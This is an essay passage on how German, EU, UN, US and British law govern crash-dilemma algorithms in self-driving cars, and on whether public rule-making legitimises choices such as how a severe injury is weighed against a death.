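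In the tunnel case, the rule appears to exclude a formula that counts the occupant double or triple. It would permit equal weights, which would make the car swerve fully and give the occupant a 50% chance of dying. That result is hard to reconcile with the commission's view that nobody may oblige a car's user to die for others. A manufacturer might avoid the problem by programming the car always to brake in a straight line, which would protect the occupant as much as the triple weight does without assigning the occupant any weight.

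For ordinary driving, the ministry did set numbers. A car crossing the path of someone with right of way must stay more than three seconds from a collision with them, and a manufacturer that uses a different figure must justify and document the change. The car must also assume that other vehicles can brake at up to 10 m/s². In the simplified version of Mobileye's formula, with the same speed and reaction time as before, that assumption would lengthen the gap from 52 to 59 metres.

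These figures trade safety against delay, as a speed limit does. The ordinance does not specify how many severe injuries are as bad as one death.

The federal motor transport authority can find out what a manufacturer has chosen by demanding access to its software and algorithms. The Act also requires the car's keeper to store data on accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves, from which the authority could estimate the weights in a learned system. But these powers belong to the authority, so a cyclist who wants to know how much her safety counts has to rely on it to request the information.

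### Should the law require cars to save more people?

Kirchmair thinks the German legislature left out the most important question, which is whether a car should protect the larger group. If the law doesn't settle this, manufacturers will, and Kirchmair thinks private companies have no authority to make such decisions about life and death.

He argues from Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life and requires states to take reasonable steps against deadly risks. Whatever the state does, it has to justify some deaths. If it forbids cars to minimise deaths, more people die than necessary, but if it requires cars to minimise them, it shares responsibility for killing the smaller group. Choosing at random would also lead to more deaths than always saving the larger group.

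Kirchmair finds some support in the European Court of Human Rights' judgment on the Moscow theatre siege, in which Russian forces used a gas that incapacitated the hostage-takers but also killed hostages. The court accepted the use of potentially lethal gas because the danger was great and the hostages had a real chance of surviving. Kirchmair concedes that the gas was also meant to save the hostages. A pedestrian on the pavement gains nothing from being hit, so the comparison supports only part of his case.

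He concludes that the Convention neither clearly requires nor clearly forbids utilitarian programming, though the duty to protect life may favour it. Most legal scholars in Germany read their constitution as forbidding such programming. Other European countries do not all give dignity the same constitutional role, so they could reasonably reach a different answer.

In *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Paulo and Kirchmair (2025) propose a method for choosing the rules for crash algorithms. They start from collective reflective equilibrium, developed by Julian Savulescu and colleagues, in which a policy has more support the better it fits both established moral theories and public preferences that have been screened for bias. If the result is unclear, they use human rights to decide. For example, surveys are divided on whether age should count, and Paulo and Kirchmair expect a Kantian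 to reject any distinction by age and a utilitarian to save the young. They therefore apply the right to equality, which favours ignoring age.

Under their rules, as Hölzer describes them, cars should above all reduce risk. Cars should also put humans before animals and property, ignore personal characteristics, save the greatest number, obey traffic law, and avoid active interference and deliberate killing as far as possible.

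The tie-breaker gives minorities some protection from majority preferences, but it cannot supply numerical weights. A scale that counts a severe injury as 0.266 of a death and one that counts it as 0.338 are equally compatible with the right to equality. The rules can also conflict. If a car can save three people by swerving into one, swerving follows the instruction to save the greatest number but goes against the instruction to avoid deliberate killing.

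### Hölzer's case for braking

Hölzer, a doctoral researcher who also works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, objects that Paulo and Kirchmair treat probabilities inconsistently. They defend trolley cases by setting uncertainty aside, but then tell regulators that "probabilities matter" without explaining how to use them. They also don't say how to compare injuries of different severity. Current systems can't reliably detect a person's age or status, or always count the people in front of them.

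Swerving increases the uncertainty. A car that leaves the road may lose grip, roll over or hit something its sensors missed, and other drivers may react unpredictably. Until engineers can estimate these dangers well enough, Hölzer wants cars to brake by default. He thinks this follows from Paulo and Kirchmair's own rules, because those rules prioritize reducing risk.

He finds support in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems that still need a driver ready to take over. It allows an evasive manoeuvre only on three conditions:

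- It is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users.
- It does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path.
- It does not force a vehicle in the other lane to brake so hard that its driver cannot cope.

The second condition affects who is harmed, although its text contains no reference to ethics. Suppose that if a car brakes, three people each have a 40% chance of dying, for an expected 1.2 deaths. If it swerves, it hits one other person, who has a 60% chance of dying, and there is a 20% chance that it loses control and kills someone else, for an expected 0.8 deaths. A car designed to minimise harm would swerve, but a car that followed the regulation would brake, however many people were in front of it.

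Hölzer is probably right that braking is the best default for current cars. But the example shows that uncertainty isn't always a reason to brake. Braking would minimise deaths here only if the chance of losing control and killing someone else were above 60%. If sensors became good enough to show that this chance was much lower, the braking rule would need a moral defence, as Davnall's would.

Hölzer also questions the evidence that the public wants cars to save more people. He suspects that Paulo and Kirchmair reversed a figure from Bigman and Gray, and that 81.6% of participants in the follow-up survey, not 17.9%, wanted larger and smaller groups treated equally. That would be surprising, because only 39.7% chose equal treatment for group size in the main survey, whose wording was more favourable to it, and support for equal treatment by age or sex fell in the follow-up.

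### European rules

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, the European Commission's expert group (Bonnefon, Černý and colleagues, 2020) thought a car's behaviour in a crash dilemma could be ethical if it followed from how the car distributes risk all the time, with the aim of making roads safer and different kinds of road user more equal. The group did not prescribe an answer to each dilemma, and it wanted the public to help settle the principles.

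As with the Munich planner, giving weight to equality can lead a car to choose a manoeuvre with more total risk. The expert group gives a reason to care about equality but doesn't say how much extra total risk to accept for it.

The binding rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles and remains in force in a version from March 2026. Like German law, it forbids weighting people by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable, and ranking people outside the vehicle below those inside. Under the regulation, manufacturers should also take the vulnerability of road users into account.

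The attention to vulnerability could conflict with the ban on weighting by personal characteristics. A cyclist is vulnerable because nothing surrounds her in a crash, and a 70-year-old pedestrian is vulnerable partly because of age. A car can protect both without breaking the ban if "vulnerability" refers only to how people travel. If it includes frailty, the car would have to use characteristics such as age, which the regulation otherwise excludes.

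The regulation also requires the car to "minimise risks to safety" for occupants and other road users. Kirchmair notes that this might or might not mean hitting a smaller group to save a larger one. If manufacturers may add the risks together, the requirement could amount to harm minimisation. If they must protect each person separately, it doesn't specify what the car should do when lowering one person's risk raises another's.

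The European Commission (2026) has since amended parts of the regulation. One change requires manufacturers to use their arrangements with suppliers and service providers to ensure that safety management covers everyone involved in developing or operating the system. This makes it clearer who is responsible for safety, but it doesn't specify how they should weigh injuries.

### The UN, the United States and Britain

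On 24 June 2026, a UN forum that sets vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the two texts, UN Regulation 185, covers vehicles from cars to buses and trucks (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The other is a global technical regulation for countries with different approval systems.

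Both are based on a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show their system poses no unreasonable risk. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

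There are good technical reasons for this. A fixed test can't cover every street, and manufacturers might design their cars to pass it. But deciding what counts as "unreasonable" requires a value judgement, and under this approach the manufacturer is the first to argue for one. Two companies could presumably both show that their cars are much safer than human drivers while weighting a severe injury differently.

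In 2016 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, issued guidance that asked manufacturers to explain how their cars would resolve conflicts between safety, mobility and obeying the law. It also asked them to develop the algorithms openly, with input from regulators, passengers and vulnerable road users. The agency replaced this guidance a year later and left ethics out.

Kirchmair reviewed American law and found no federal or state rule on crash dilemmas. Arizona, for example, requires a car to reach a "minimal risk condition" if its driving system fails, but this concerns how to end a trip safely, not whom to protect in a crash. Federal officials use the value of a statistical life to assess regulations, but manufacturers do not have to use it in their software.

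Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general aim that self-driving cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles after consulting businesses, road users and safety groups, and to put it before Parliament. The Act itself contains no rule for dividing unavoidable harm, but ministers could use the statement to adopt one publicly.

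### Does a public decision answer the objection?

Public rule-making by a legislature partly addresses the charge of dogmatism. A law passed by parliament, rather than a company's preferred moral theory, bars German manufacturers from giving more weight to rich people, men or the young. A Bundestag committee recommended the amended bill with votes from the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats and the opposition Free Democrats. The government published its reasons, and voters who disagree can campaign to change the law.

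The commission that did the preparatory work had less claim to speak for everyone. Its members included a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research, the president of the German automobile club, a bishop and the head of a consumer federation. No member represented an organisation of cyclists or pedestrians. Parliament adopted some of the commission's advice almost word for word, so its membership matters more than that of a body that only gives advice.

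A law can also impose a contested value. People who think the young deserve priority because they have had less of life must accept cars that ignore age, and those who would rather die than live with a severe disability must accept that life ranks above bodily integrity. The German reluctance to offset lives against one another draws on a Kantian idea of dignity that many utilitarians reject. Rawls would not necessarily call these laws illegitimate, since citizens can accept a fair vote on a question that has several reasonable answers. But the people who lose the vote still live under values they don't share, and the same would be true if parliament adopted a utilitarian formula.

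The larger gap is in what legislatures have not decided. The German and European rules publish no weight for a severe injury, so nobody can complain about it the way a driver can complain to a council about a posted speed limit. Passing a general law does not give public authority to every number a manufacturer later enters under it.

The German ministry could close part of that gap by publishing a range of weights for severe injuries. The German ordinance already sets a public three-second margin, and a manufacturer may depart from it only with documented reasons. The same terms could apply to the weights. The ministry would then have to defend its range to people who think a severe injury is nearly as bad as death, and to people who think no number of injuries could justify a death.
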